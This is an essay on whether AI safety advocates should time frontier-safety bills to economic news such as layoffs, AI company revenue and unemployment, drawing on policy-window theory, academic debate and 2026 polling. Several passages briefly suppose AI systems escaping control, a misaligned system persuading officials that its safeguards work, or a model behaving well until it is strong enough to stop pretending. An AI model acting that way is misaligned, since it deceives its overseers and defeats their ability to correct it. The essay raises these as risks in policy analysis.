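# Using economic news about AI to time AI safety proposals

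## What the claim says and how policy windows work

AI safety policy aims to keep advanced AI from causing serious harm through misuse, accidents or systems that escape their operators' control. Many of the research institutes, charities and lobbying groups that work on it want some form of frontier safety law, which would regulate how companies build, test, secure or release the most capable AI models. Their arguments have relied heavily on capability evaluations, which test what a model can do, such as how long a task it can finish or which cyberattacks it can carry out.

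Some people in the field think this is the wrong evidence to lead with. They believe legislators and voters pay little attention to test scores but respond to economic signals, meaning public news about AI's effect on company revenue, layoffs, unemployment or productivity. Much of that news is a lagging indicator, a measure that moves only after the change it reflects has happened. They accept this delay and argue that safety organisations should write their bills and plans now, keep them up to date, and bring them out when economic news opens a policy window, the short period in which a problem, a workable proposal and political will coincide.

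The argument rests on four premises, and any one of them could be false while the others hold.

1. Economic signals move legislators and voters more than capability evaluations do.
2. They move them toward frontier safety laws, and not only toward labour and tax measures: rules on layoff reporting, unemployment benefits, retraining or taxing AI firms, which leave model development as it is.
3. Enough time remains to act when the signal arrives.
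4. Proposals that groups prepare beforehand do better than proposals that officials improvise.

The blogger gabsherm argues in *The Pre-Positioning Problem* that the content of crisis legislation comes almost entirely from proposals already on paper and from people whom lawmakers already trust. That would apply to a large cyberattack as well as an economic crisis, so the premise about preparation doesn't depend on the rest of the claim. But waiting for a crisis may be risky, because gabsherm also thinks AI may go from fairly limited to capable of large-scale harm within years, which would leave advocates only a handful of windows. If the economic figures that lawmakers trust most are also the last to arrive, the most persuasive news may come too late to be of much use.

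The argument also has to connect job losses to AI safety. In a comment on *The Milton Friedman Model of Policy Change*, a LessWrong forum essay about how Washington makes policy, one reader agreed that mass unemployment might spark change but asked why that change would address misalignment (AI systems pursuing goals their makers did not intend) and not just automation. This is a hard question for the argument because the obvious responses for a legislator alarmed by layoffs do not affect how companies train models.

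No study seems to have compared how well the two kinds of news persuade lawmakers. The evidence for the claim that economic news persuades better is therefore indirect and comes from polls, message experiments and the record of bills.

### How quickly each economic signal moves

Company revenue moves fastest. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had a run rate (recent revenue projected over a full year) of about $81 billion on 31 October 2026, up from roughly $71 billion a month earlier, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Run-Rate Revenue Jumps $10B To $81B*. The $81 billion figure comes from a filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). It is therefore firmer than the $65 billion figure for the end of July, which Reuters' *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source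 says* (2026) attributed to one unnamed source. An increase from $65 billion to $81 billion would be growth of about a quarter in three months. Revenue measures how much customers pay, but it doesn't show that anybody lost work, and plenty of legislators would count its growth as good news.

Layoff announcements come almost as quickly and are much harder to interpret. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps dismissed workers find new jobs, counts the job cuts that US employers announce each month and records the reasons they give. *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026) put the November total at 75,321, up 71% from October. Employers blamed AI for 20,992 of those cuts, or 28%. The German market report *US-Arbeitsmarkt* (2026) makes clear that these are planned cuts, not completed dismissals.

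CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026) reports that November's AI figure was more than sixteen times October's, which it puts at about 1,300. Firms' use of AI did not change that much in four weeks, but a few big announcements can produce such a jump. Consumer products companies announced 16,807 of November's cuts, against 2,304 a year earlier, and employers in Ohio announced 15,790. Procter & Gamble, based in Ohio, said that month that it would shrink its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030. Blumenfeld gives no number for the company, but its plan, spread over several years, may well account for most of the rise.

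Employers also choose which reason to give for job cuts. A firm that hired too many people a few years ago has a reason to attribute its cuts to AI, since that sounds like foresight, while a firm that fears bad publicity has a reason to call automation a restructuring. Outsiders can rarely tell which has happened. The ranking of reasons also changes. By October, market and economic conditions had overtaken AI as the reason employers cited most in 2026, according to Bloomberg's *US firms announce fewest October job cuts in three years* (2026). A campaigner could truthfully say that employers have attributed 142,393 job cuts to AI this year, 160% more than in the same months of 2025, and an opponent could truthfully reply that total announced cuts are down 41%.

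Unemployment responds later. The delay comes from the economy, since the government publishes the rate within days of the end of the month. Many firms stop hiring before they dismiss anyone, and some people who lose a job soon find another. After the financial crisis, the US rate peaked at 10% in October 2009, four months after the recession had ended. The rate can also miss the change entirely, because it counts only people who have a job or are looking for one. In November 2026, when AI-attributed cuts leapt, unemployment fell to 4.0%, its lowest since January 2025. The Los Angeles Times, in *U.S. loses jobs, but unemployment falls to 4%* (2026), reported that employers had cut a net 6,000 jobs and that 178,000 people had left the workforce. A Reuters story in The Straits Times, *US economy unexpectedly shed jobs in November; unemployment rate falls to 4%* (2026), attributed the drop from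 4.5% a year earlier to a smaller workforce. It also described young Americans as all but shut out of the labour market, which the headline rate does not show.

Productivity, meaning output per hour of work, is the slowest and vaguest signal. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (2026) reports that it rose 2.1% over the year to the third quarter of 2026. The annualized rate for the quarter alone was 3.6%, but quarterly rates are volatile, and the bureau had just revised the previous quarter's from 1.4% to 2.1%, according to ANI's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). The latest annual figure is slightly below the 2.2% average for the business cycle that began at the end of 2019, about three years before ChatGPT, so it doesn't by itself show an effect from AI. Labour's share of output fell to 53.0%, the lowest since the series began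 in 1947, which might make a better headline, though it too has many possible causes.

Capability evaluations can come before all of this because testers need only the model. METR, a research group that tests AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it completes half the time, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more and warned that METR's current tasks give unreliable readings above that level. The practical complaint against using this number to persuade a legislature is that listeners need most of this explanation to understand it.

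### Kingdon's three streams

The idea that a proposal should wait for its moment comes from political science. In the late 1970s, John Kingdon conducted 247 interviews with congressional staff, officials, lobbyists and others working on health and transport in Washington, asking which subjects occupied them and why. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), he described three streams that run through government largely independently. The first is problems, the conditions people have come to think government should do something about. The second is proposals, which specialists draft, criticise and recombine over many years. The third is politics, which includes elections, the national mood and pressure from organised interests. Big changes become likely when somebody joins all three.

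Kingdon was adapting older work on how organisations decide. That work treated problems, solutions and participants as separate things that combine unpredictably, as Brookings recounts in *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026). DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, who survey current research on the framework, stress that the chance to join the streams can be brief. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) point out that attention often jumps to another problem before anyone can work through the options, so the answer has to exist first. This is the reverse of the common picture of government, in which officials notice a problem and then look for an answer. Cairney and Zahariadis add that many windows open, and most close before anyone uses them.

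In Kingdon's account, successful advocates therefore keep their solutions ready and attach them to whatever problem comes up. Power to Persuade's *Tips for policy success* quotes the phrase "lie in wait" for this. A proposal survives among specialists if it looks technically feasible, fits their values, has a tolerable cost and seems likely to win public acceptance. Advocates also spend years getting people used to it, and a draft is of little use if no staffer has seen it before the window opens.

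Conditions become recognised problems by three routes. Indicators are numbers collected routinely, such as highway deaths or prices. Focusing events are crises, disasters, or sometimes powerful personal experiences or symbols. Feedback is what officials learn from existing programmes through complaints, audits and overspending. Revenue, the Challenger count, unemployment and productivity are all indicators, and Kingdon thought that indicators often need a push from something more vivid. Some do win attention, and the textbook chapter *Policy Streams and “Windows” of Opportunity* from Maricopa Community Colleges gives the example of the rise in opioid deaths that doctors began to report in the early 2000s. But statistical changes often go ignored, and interest groups, agencies and advocates have to pick up the numbers and use them.

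Kingdon's account gives one reason to think layoffs could lead to frontier safety laws and one reason to doubt it. He found that the link between problem and solution can be loose. Advocates of urban mass transit promoted it first as a cure for traffic congestion, then for pollution, then as an answer to the energy crisis, while the trains they proposed stayed much the same. By that precedent, worry about jobs could help pass a rule on testing AI models. But he also found that a policy window can close when officials feel they have dealt with the matter. A retraining bill might make Congress feel that it had dealt with AI, and the window would then close without helping a safety bill.

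Windows also open for purely political reasons. Democrats took back full control of Congress in the midterm elections of 3 November 2026. In Kingdon's account, this kind of turnover is one of the most common ways a window opens, because new committee chairs want subjects of their own. The Los Angeles Times gave frustration with the high cost of living as one reason for the Democrats' win, so the new majority arrives concerned about prices, but President Trump can still veto its bills.

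### Why attention arrives suddenly and fades

Thomas Birkland gave the focusing event a precise definition in *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (1998). It is a sudden, fairly rare event that does harm or reveals the possibility of greater future harm, concentrates the harm on a place or community, and becomes known to the public and policymakers at the same time. The last condition matters because when everybody learns at once, the officials and companies that normally manage an issue lose the head start they would have used to define it, and groups on the losing side get a hearing.

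In *After Disaster* (1997), Birkland found that different kinds of disaster mobilise different groups. Oil spills bring out environmental groups that already exist and have demands ready. Earthquakes and hurricanes mostly bring out scientists and officials, since no organised public speaks for future victims. Many events produce no policy change. The encyclopedia article *Agenda Setting and the Policy Process* also makes this point, and attributes change to whether people learn something from the failure as well as whether they notice it.

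*Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), an essay by the economist Anthony Downs, describes a five-stage cycle of public attention. First, a bad condition exists, but only experts and interest groups care. Second, a dramatic event alarms the public, which is briefly enthusiastic about solving the problem. Third, people realise what a solution would cost and who would have to give something up. Fourth, interest declines as people grow discouraged, threatened or bored. Fifth, the issue enters a long period in which it gets only occasional notice. Downs observed that conditions are often worse before the alarm than after it, an early statement of the worry about lag. He thought the cycle was typical of problems that hurt a minority and arise from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful few. AI layoffs fit that description as long as they fall on a limited group and everyone else enjoys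 cheaper services. If they spread to most households, the cycle might not follow its usual course.

In Downs's last stage, institutions that governments created during the burst of enthusiasm tend to outlive it. A bill that sets up an inspectorate or a standing duty to report would therefore keep working after the public moved on, while a bill that requires Congress to vote again would depend on public interest that he expected to vanish.

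Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones's *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993) describes policy as stable for decades and then subject to abrupt change. Policy stays stable while a small community of specialists and friendly officials controls an issue and the public sees it as favourable or dull. It changes when that image turns negative and opponents take the issue to other places, such as courts, state governments or new congressional committees. Their best-known case is American nuclear power, which a close circle of promoters ran through the 1950s and 1960s. Critics then publicly linked it to danger and pressed the point in hearings, and by the end of the 1970s utilities had stopped ordering reactors. *The Politics of Attention* (2005), by the same two writers, argues that governments respond disproportionately to information. Officials ignore a worsening indicator for a long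 time, then overreact because the neglect has piled up.

Advocates who prepare for such moments often cite the economist Milton Friedman. In the preface to the 1982 edition of *Capitalism and Freedom*, he wrote that only a crisis, actual or perceived, produces real change, and that when one comes, "the actions that are taken depend on the ideas that are lying around". He saw his job as keeping alternatives available until then. *The Milton Friedman Model of Policy Change* advises people who work on AI to publish predictions and proposals early, let unsuitable crises pass, and, when a good enough one arrives, point out that it was foreseeable and present the proposals they have prepared.

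Friedman offered his remark as an observation, and it has weaknesses. The LessWrong essayist is about 90% confident in it but doubts the word "only". A reader of the essay objected that the Trump administration has made many changes that politicians once thought unthinkable, with no crisis to justify them. Another warned that officials should expect many binders, from groups that vary widely in honesty. Friedman's remark explains why an unprepared group loses, but not why one prepared group would beat another, and AI companies and trade unions can write drafts too.

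### A statistic, a layoff and a test report

Together, these accounts give fairly definite expectations for different kinds of AI news. A slow-moving statistic should do little for a long time. Unemployment at 4.0% and productivity growth at 2.1% would not put anything on a legislative agenda by themselves, and unemployment is currently falling, which weakens the argument. Other statistics also compete for attention. Commenting on the November jobs report, Olu Sonola of the ratings agency Fitch told reporters that the risk lay in inflation, not the labour market. If Baumgartner and Jones are right, rising unemployment would eventually produce a large and sudden response, but nobody could say at what level, so it would be a poor basis for timing a campaign.

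A mass layoff at a well-known company comes much closer to Birkland's definition. It is sudden, it harms identifiable people in a particular place, and policymakers learn of it at the same time as the public. Readers of the LessWrong essay imagined a private equity firm that buys a famous company, dismisses 90% of the staff and says AI will do the work. One of them called this unemployment with "a name and a face". Another thought it just as likely that older firms would fade and new ones would employ fewer people, without any single event for the press to cover. Layoffs are also common, so one would stand out only if it were unusually large or the company were unusually candid about the reason. Even then, Downs would expect months of attention at most. Birkland's comparison of disasters suggests that unions would be the main group active in those months, because layoffs mobilise them, and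 their demands concern notice, pay and retraining. A safety organisation would have to join them and explain why model testing belongs among those demands.

A technical test report looks weakest on nearly every count. Experts read it first, it has no victims, and its subject has the dull technical image that Baumgartner and Jones say keeps an issue among specialists. But Birkland's definition of a focusing event includes events that reveal the possibility of greater harm later, so a test in which a model did something plainly alarming, to a target the public recognised, could qualify. An issue that stays among specialists can also still produce rules. An agency official who can read METR's chart may act on it without waiting for voters to care, so the premise that economic news persuades better could be true of Congress but false of regulators.

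## The case for acting when job losses come, and the objections

The fullest argument for using job losses this way is Sterri and Skjelbred's *Automation and its Discontents* (2025), published in the journal *Philosophy of AI*. They think humanity may need a long-lasting ban on research into advanced AI to survive it, and they see anger over rapid automation as the most promising way to get one. This goes well beyond keeping a bill ready, because a ban is the strictest possible frontier safety law. They also suggest that its supporters might, for a time, have reason to let automation harm people.

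They reached this view by rejecting a different plan, which relied on AI accidents.

### Accidents as warning shots

*AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, describes four ways humanity might survive AI. Scientists might fail to build extremely powerful systems, governments might ban the research, the systems might have goals that leave people alone, or people might reliably detect and disable the ones that don't. They call the ban a "cultural plateau" and see large obstacles to it. Few people agree that AI threatens humanity, the commercial rewards tempt everybody, and a developer that stops gives its rivals the lead. To illustrate the lack of agreement, they quote an interview in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said there was no emergency yet: "We just have a line on a graph that weirdos like me believe in." This is the usual complaint about leading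 with capability evaluations, though Amodei himself takes the graph seriously.

An accident might persuade governments even if the graph does not. Cappelen and colleagues think a warning shot, an accident or near miss that alarms people without doing irreversible harm, could convince governments of the danger and give them something specific to agree on, such as banning the capability that caused it. It would have to be large, clearly caused by an AI system, and hard to blame on a fault that engineers could fix. They point out that the Hindenburg disaster ended the development of airships and that Three Mile Island and Chernobyl made it much harder to build nuclear reactors. But cars kill more than a million people a year and air pollution kills about seven million, and governments have not banned cars or the machines that pollute.

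The uncomfortable part of their argument is that preventing accidents may also do harm. They imagine an AI system in 2030 that could destroy a small city. A safety technology stops it, so nobody halts development, and in 2040 a stronger system gets past the same technology and destroys humanity. They recommend "accident leveraging", working to turn an accident or near miss into a ban, but don't conclude that engineers should stop preventing accidents.

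Sterri and Skjelbred doubt that this strategy would work, and they think it is probably wrong to make serious accidents more likely for the sake of a benefit that may never come. If a system malfunctions and kills a few people, companies can call it a glitch and promise a repair. If it nearly kills everyone, it may be too late for a law. There may also be no smaller accident first. They cite Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argued in 2017 that there would be no fire alarm for dangerous AI, and Nick Bostrom, who described how a system might behave well until it was strong enough to stop pretending.

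In a reply in the same journal, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne said that they had never proposed causing accidents, or allowing them in the morally relevant sense, and wanted only to put more effort into what happens afterwards. This answers much of the ethical objection, but it fits poorly with their original paper, where they suggested that people who want to use accidents may have reason to prefer liability after the fact to licensing in advance. They acknowledged there that liability is less likely to prevent accidents.

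### From layoffs to a ban

Sterri and Skjelbred also propose using harm to win a ban, but the harm is unemployment rather than an accident. They expect AI to take over tasks in many sectors. Economists disagree about the long-run effect on jobs and wages, but Sterri and Skjelbred's argument requires only that rapid replacement puts people out of work faster than they can move into other work. Some will need time to search, and others will have to retrain because nobody will pay for their old skills. Many may not bother to retrain, seeing no point in spending two years qualifying for a job that AI will be doing by the time they finish. Sterri and Skjelbred call this "anticipatory helplessness."

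Proponents of acting when job losses come expect the losses to cause anger, as they did among the Luddites, and think this anger would be harder to deflect than alarm over an accident. A company can repair a model that malfunctions, but a model that replaces workers is doing what the company sold it to do.

Job losses also anger people whom AI safety groups don't reach. Unions and campaigners for economic justice are the obvious allies, and owners of small and medium-sized businesses might join if AI threatened to ruin them. Sterri and Skjelbred think labour movements are better placed to coordinate across borders than safety organisations, which consist of a small elite. They expect that once the employment crisis is undeniable, there will be broad support for freezing AI at a level where it can't threaten more jobs. The freeze would also stop anyone from building systems that could threaten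 everybody's lives.

The LessWrong reader asked why mass unemployment would lead anyone to address misalignment. One answer is that a freeze deals with both problems, but this works only for a freeze or something close to it. A law requiring companies to test whether their models deceive people or carry out cyberattacks does nothing for a dismissed bookkeeper, because a model can pass those tests and still do her job. Layoffs therefore make the strongest case for a freeze, which would be the hardest measure to pass, and only a weak case for testing and reporting rules.

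Sterri and Skjelbred also think workers will unite only if automation arrives as a rapid shock from outside. If it is gradual, they expect new kinds of work to absorb some of the people who lose their jobs, governments and employers to calm the rest with small concessions, and individuals to blame themselves for failing to learn new skills. This leads to their most contentious suggestion, that in the short run safety advocates might have reason to support policies that speed automation up and to oppose policies that soften it, such as labour protections, taxes on the use of AI, and income transfers like a universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone). The policies they might oppose overlap heavily with the labour and tax measures that legislators tend to propose when layoffs make the news.

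They concede that businesses have adopted AI quite slowly so far, and take this as a sign that adoption has room to accelerate. It could equally mean that the shock they need isn't coming. Procter & Gamble's staged job cuts look more like the gradual change that, on their account, mobilises nobody.

Cappelen and colleagues raised other doubts in their reply. They know of no good example of labour unrest leading to a permanent ban on automation in any field. The Luddites lost, and unrest usually only delays automation, although New Jersey still forbids drivers to pump their own petrol under a law partly inspired by worries about automation. They also doubt that unrest in one country would change policy in others. Angry workers in the United States have little influence over Chinese policy, and any country that kept developing AI while others stopped could expect faster growth. They add that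 AI becomes harder to remove as more businesses use it, so rapid automation might make a ban less likely even as it made more people want one. They say they are unsure how to weigh these effects.

The point about borders is serious for the worldwide ban that Sterri and Skjelbred want. It matters less for a national safety law, since American legislators answer to American workers. The point about dependence applies to both. If Congress acts after most large employers have rebuilt their operations around AI, it will hear from those employers as well as from the people they dismissed.

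### Harm, unrest and secrecy

Sterri and Skjelbred admit that their strategy is "ethically dubious", because it means permitting harm now to prevent a catastrophe that might not happen. They argue that society already accepts this kind of harm. Business ethics generally holds that a firm may replace workers with machines when that is profitable, if it follows basic procedures such as giving notice, and automation has made people much richer since the Industrial Revolution. They consider deliberately exploiting accidents closer to terrorism.

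The defence has two weaknesses. Automation is considered acceptable largely because nearly everyone is expected to benefit in the long run, but the strategy aims to stop it before most of those benefits arrive. And even if a firm may automate jobs to make money, it doesn't obviously follow that a campaigner may oppose unemployment relief to make the unemployed angrier.

Unrest could also increase other risks, and Sterri and Skjelbred describe three ways this might happen. Unemployment among highly educated people could increase the number who are both able and willing to use AI to commit atrocities. Economic instability could bring fascist or authoritarian governments to power, which would make international agreement on AI less likely. Rising tension between countries could increase the chance of nuclear war or an engineered pandemic.

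Sterri and Skjelbred reply that trying to slow automation instead would be hard, because there is no coalition for it until workers feel threatened, and dangerous, because a ban on deploying AI would leave research untouched. Investors would keep funding stronger systems while they waited for the ban to fail, and when it did, companies would release those systems all at once. This is a reasonable case against banning deployment alone, but it does little to show that angry voters would choose a ban on frontier research over an authoritarian who promised them their jobs back. Sterri and Skjelbred also say advocates must permit enough automation to alarm workers but not so much that society falls into chaos. They think this may not be hard for now because adoption is slow, but no group of advocates has that much control over the pace of automation.

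The plan's practical problem is that it depends on secrecy. Unions are unlikely to trust an ally who had worked to speed up the layoffs, so Sterri and Skjelbred say the safety community would have to divide the work, with some people pushing automation forward and others building the coalition against it. Public discovery would defeat the purpose, and whether the community could avoid it "remains an open question". The plan has already appeared in an academic journal that anybody can read, which makes secrecy harder.

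None of these three problems applies to the more modest advice to have a proposal ready when layoffs come. A safety organisation could draft its bill, support retraining and unemployment benefits in the meantime, and approach unions honestly. If Sterri and Skjelbred are right, this would make the public calmer. The organisation would also have allies with reason to trust it.

### Would the layoffs come first?

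The most important objection about timing is that AI systems may become dangerous before they cause mass layoffs. Companies need to change their procedures, satisfy regulators and persuade customers before they can replace people, while a laboratory training a stronger model faces fewer barriers. Sterri and Skjelbred answer that training is extremely expensive and investors will stop funding it unless they expect profits. AI companies therefore have to release products in stages and show that customers buy them, so rapid automation may well arrive before models can threaten humanity.

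Daniel Kokotajlo had already questioned this sort of reasoning in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020). Many people used world GDP to judge how soon and how fast transformative AI would arrive. Kokotajlo cares about the date of the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. It might come well before any visible disaster, perhaps on the day a dangerous system is deployed or finishes training. Faster growth and the point of no return would both result from improvements in AI, but from different abilities and after different delays, so he sees no reason to expect them to arrive together.

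Kokotajlo lists reasons growth could come later. New abilities usually appear first in very expensive systems. Replacing workers across the economy requires AI that costs less than the workers, whereas a single system that costs a million dollars a day could still be worth running as a political faction's secret strategist. Raising output means designing products, building factories and displacing established firms, which may take years, while a political or military takeover could be quicker. Rival governments might keep their best AI off the market. A misaligned system might not need to seize power if it could persuade officials that its safeguards worked and that the people asking for more were paranoid.

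Kokotajlo offers the European empires as a precedent. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, yet world economic growth didn't pick up much until about 1850. He warns against relying heavily on such analogies, and says that his arguments are inconclusive and that the point of no return could come years after growth accelerates.

Kokotajlo considers an objection close to Sterri and Skjelbred's, that there are far more ways for AI to be useful than to be catastrophic, so some economic effect should show up first. He replies that a visible acceleration might require automating, say, 30% of the tasks people do, and that by then AI could plausibly do at least one thing that leads to disaster.

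Job losses might show up well before faster GDP growth does, because a firm can dismiss half its staff without producing anything more. But Kokotajlo's points about cost and delay apply to layoffs nearly as well as to output. In a comment on the post, he agreed that the leading countries' GDP would be a better measure than world GDP, though he thought most of his argument still held. He much preferred the market value of the leading AI companies, which investors can revise in an afternoon. In one of his scenarios, hugely profitable weaker systems frighten the public while growth is still ordinary.

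The investor argument has another problem if companies use their best models internally before they sell them. Investors need to see that a company can make money, but it can do that without selling its strongest model. A company could earn tens of billions from last year's model and spend the proceeds on a better one that only its own engineers use. If that model speeds up their research, the gap between the company's best model and the one its customers have would grow. The public would see rising revenue but no layoffs from the strongest system, because no outside employer would have it.

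Anthropic's revenue climbed in 2026 while unemployment fell, which fits part of this pattern. Revenue is not profit, and investors may want much more, but they have evidently kept investing without waiting for mass unemployment. The investor argument gives reason to expect some commercial signal before the most dangerous models arrive, but that signal is more likely to be revenue than layoffs, and revenue is less likely to lead workers to protest.

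### A worked example of the timing

Acting on an economic signal helps only if two delays together are shorter than the time left:

(months from capability to signal) + (months from signal to law in force) < (months left)

The months left to pass a law run from when models can first replace many workers to when models become so dangerous that a law should already be in force.

Suppose the length of task that AI can complete doubles every four months. If a legislature takes fifteen months to pass a law and bring it into force, that length will double 3.75 times in the meantime, growing about 13-fold. Starting from the 16 hours METR measured for Claude Mythos Preview, it would reach more than five working weeks. A bill that legislators wrote with the 16-hour model in mind would take effect when models could carry out month-long projects. Over the same fifteen months, the length would grow about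 4.4-fold if the doubling time were seven months, and about 2.4-fold if it were a year.

Whether that is too late depends on how far apart the job-replacing models and the dangerous ones are, which nobody knows. For illustration, suppose models become capable enough to cause mass layoffs when they can complete week-long tasks (40 hours), and too dangerous to leave unregulated when they can complete year-long tasks (2,000 hours). That is a fiftyfold increase, or about 5.6 doublings. At four months per doubling, the dangerous models arrive about 23 months after the job-replacing ones. If layoffs follow the capability by a year and the law takes another fifteen months, the law comes into force after 27 months, about four months late.

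| What changes from the starting case | Capability to signal (months) | Signal to law (months) | Time left (months) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 12 | 15 | 23 | 4 months late |
| A prepared bill becomes law in nine months | 12 | 9 | 23 | 2 months to spare |
| Revenue prompts the law, instead of layoffs | 3 | 15 | 23 | 5 months to spare |
| Layoffs take two years to appear | 24 | 15 | 23 | 16 months late |
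| Task length doubles every seven months | 12 | 15 | 40 | 13 months to spare |
| Task length doubles every three months | 12 | 15 | 17 | 10 months late |
| Danger begins at ten-week tasks | 12 | 15 | 13 | 14 months late |

In the starting case the law comes only slightly too late, so modest changes would put it in time. A law in force within about ten and a half months of the layoffs would be in time, and so would the original fifteen-month law if task length doubled every five months instead of every four. The best argument for writing a bill early is that having it ready can shorten the time spent legislating, but it can't shorten the wait for the layoffs. If they take two years to appear, even a law passed on the day of the announcement would come too late.

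Faster adoption of existing models would bring the layoffs forward, as Sterri and Skjelbred want, but it would probably also shorten the time left. By their own account, sales persuade investors to pay for stronger models. They also say that workers who expect automation may mobilise before it happens. If so, the wait for a signal could be much shorter than a year, and the outlook better than the starting case suggests.

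The example uses task length as a rough stand-in for danger, but a model might help somebody make a weapon without being able to work alone for a week. It also treats danger as beginning on a single day. If risk builds up over many models, a law that comes four months late still limits the later ones. The fifteen-month delay is a guess about one legislature. The worldwide ban that Sterri and Skjelbred propose needs many governments to agree, so the delay would presumably be longer.

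### Who controls the debate once it is about jobs

Anton Leicht, who writes about the politics of AI, agrees in *AI & Jobs* with much of the case for using economic signals. He considers job disruption one of the few effects of advanced AI that mainstream politicians already understand. People know what losing a job means, and voters remember what happened to the Rust Belt and the coal regions, but there is no such precedent for losing control of an AI system. He also thinks both American parties could see an advantage in the subject, Democrats by tying layoffs to the Republicans' friends in Silicon Valley and Republicans by presenting themselves as defenders of work.

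Leicht is much less sure that experts on advanced AI will benefit. His test for a proposal is whether a mainstream politician would happily introduce it as a draft bill tomorrow, and he thinks the existing ideas about jobs fail it. Universal basic income is unpopular once people suspect they will pay for it, few voters want a guaranteed share of computing power in place of a salary, and legal barriers to adopting AI would not last long against foreign competition. If experts have nothing better, he expects political operatives to adapt what they already have, such as tariffs or plans to break up large technology companies. This is a strong argument for preparing early, but it is about employment policy rather than AI safety.

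*AI Policy & Labor Politics* warned that jobs could push every other AI issue aside. At the launch of Stargate, a $500 billion data-centre project, executives promised sweeping changes to science and productivity, but reporters kept asking about employment. The paper describes three options for safety groups, each with a drawback. They could side with the workers and industries that AI threatens, but officials who favour the technology would then be less willing to listen. Safety groups had already taken this approach when they sought the support of the actors' union SAG-AFTRA for SB 1047, a Californian safety bill. They could side with the technology companies and share the blame when the public turned on them. Or they could stay neutral and find that no politician would make an effort for them.

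Leicht's *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* extends the warning to mass campaigning. Popular movements need simple demands that stay the same, but sound safety policy keeps changing with the technology. A movement formed around pausing at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, would now have an unworkable demand. Road safety campaigners can count deaths and change their demands while keeping their purpose, but nobody can measure a fall in the risk of human extinction. Some apparent victories might do harm, such as companies keeping their strongest models for internal use instead of releasing them. Leicht expects members to drift towards jobs, the environment or general dislike of technology companies, because those causes are easier to campaign on.

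Leicht also worries that organised support looks manufactured. In 2025, 99 senators voted to strip a ban on state AI laws from a bill, and he thinks they did so because the public opposition seemed genuine. Opponents of safety groups already accuse them of faking such support. The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars*, a piece in a partisan newsletter, claims that safety groups harvested populist views on the right through a campaign group called Humans First. Whether or not that is true, a hidden plan to exploit layoffs would be very useful to their accusers. Leicht prefers narrow organisations with an evident stake, and his model is Encode, a youth group that has made progress on laws against child sexual abuse material.

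Humans First takes nearly the opposite view. Alex McCoy, who leads its work with the left, said in Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* that people feel economic problems now, but that this "doesn't mean that they don't believe in Skynet", the hostile AI of the *Terminator* films. On this view, safety advocates should start with people's worries about jobs and accept less control over the message in return for a much larger audience. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* describes how little connects the groups that such a coalition would have to hold together, including Hollywood writers striking over AI clauses, towns protesting against data centres and researchers writing about the singularity.

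The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists who work on AI safety, found that the public ranks existential risk last among possible worries about AI, below job losses and effects on relationships. McCoy could take that as a reason to start with jobs, and Leicht as a reason to expect that the conversation will never move beyond them.

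## What polls show about jobs, AI risk and voters' priorities

Polls can check some of the assumptions McCoy and Leicht make about what voters care about. They measure worry, support and salience, which commentators often confuse. Worry is how much people fear something, support is whether they favour a policy when a pollster describes it to them, and salience is how high an issue ranks among their concerns. People can worry about AI and support strict rules for it while giving it almost no weight when they vote.

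Polls in the autumn of 2026 found that about 80% of voters wanted the government to keep AI under human control, but only about 3% wanted this and also cared about AI more than any other issue. In a congressional race with 1,000 voters, those shares would be 800 and 30 people. If their congressman voted against an AI safety bill, the other 770 might be annoyed if they heard about it, but they would still choose a candidate because of prices, immigration or party loyalty. About half of the 30 would already have planned to vote for his opponent, so he would lose about 15 supporters, and donations from AI companies might win him more than that.

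Support for AI rules is already high, so the case for using economic signals depends mostly on whether they make AI a higher priority for voters. Layoffs could do this directly, or by linking AI to an issue that is already near the top of voters' lists.

### Worry and support in 2026

The Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, interviewed 2,140 American adults on 24–28 September 2026, with a margin of error of 2.9 points. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly. Asked about goals for the government's approach to AI, about eight in ten called keeping AI under human control "extremely" or "very" important, and about as many said the same of protecting workers (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026). About half said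 so of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer of competing with China.

Respondents rated each goal separately, so they could call all of them very important. Still, jobs had no clear advantage over control on this question, and Democrats and Republicans gave similar answers on both. Some people hold both worries, roughly as McCoy would have predicted. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver, told the Associated Press that his main concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks, and then brought up *The Terminator*.

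In an October poll by ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos, 73% of respondents saw a "high risk" of AI being involved in hacking secure computer systems, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. That was the highest share for any danger, ahead of the loss of many jobs at 65% and human extinction at 33%. This suggests that the public responds to more than economic harm, including a danger that capability evaluations test for. Respondents may have been thinking of criminals who use AI as well as systems that act on their own, though.

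Majorities in both parties saw a high risk of hacking and job losses, but 66% of Democrats saw a high risk of economic inequality, compared with 36% of Republicans. A campaign about layoffs could therefore lose Republicans if it became about who gets rich from AI, a shift that unions and their allies would find natural.

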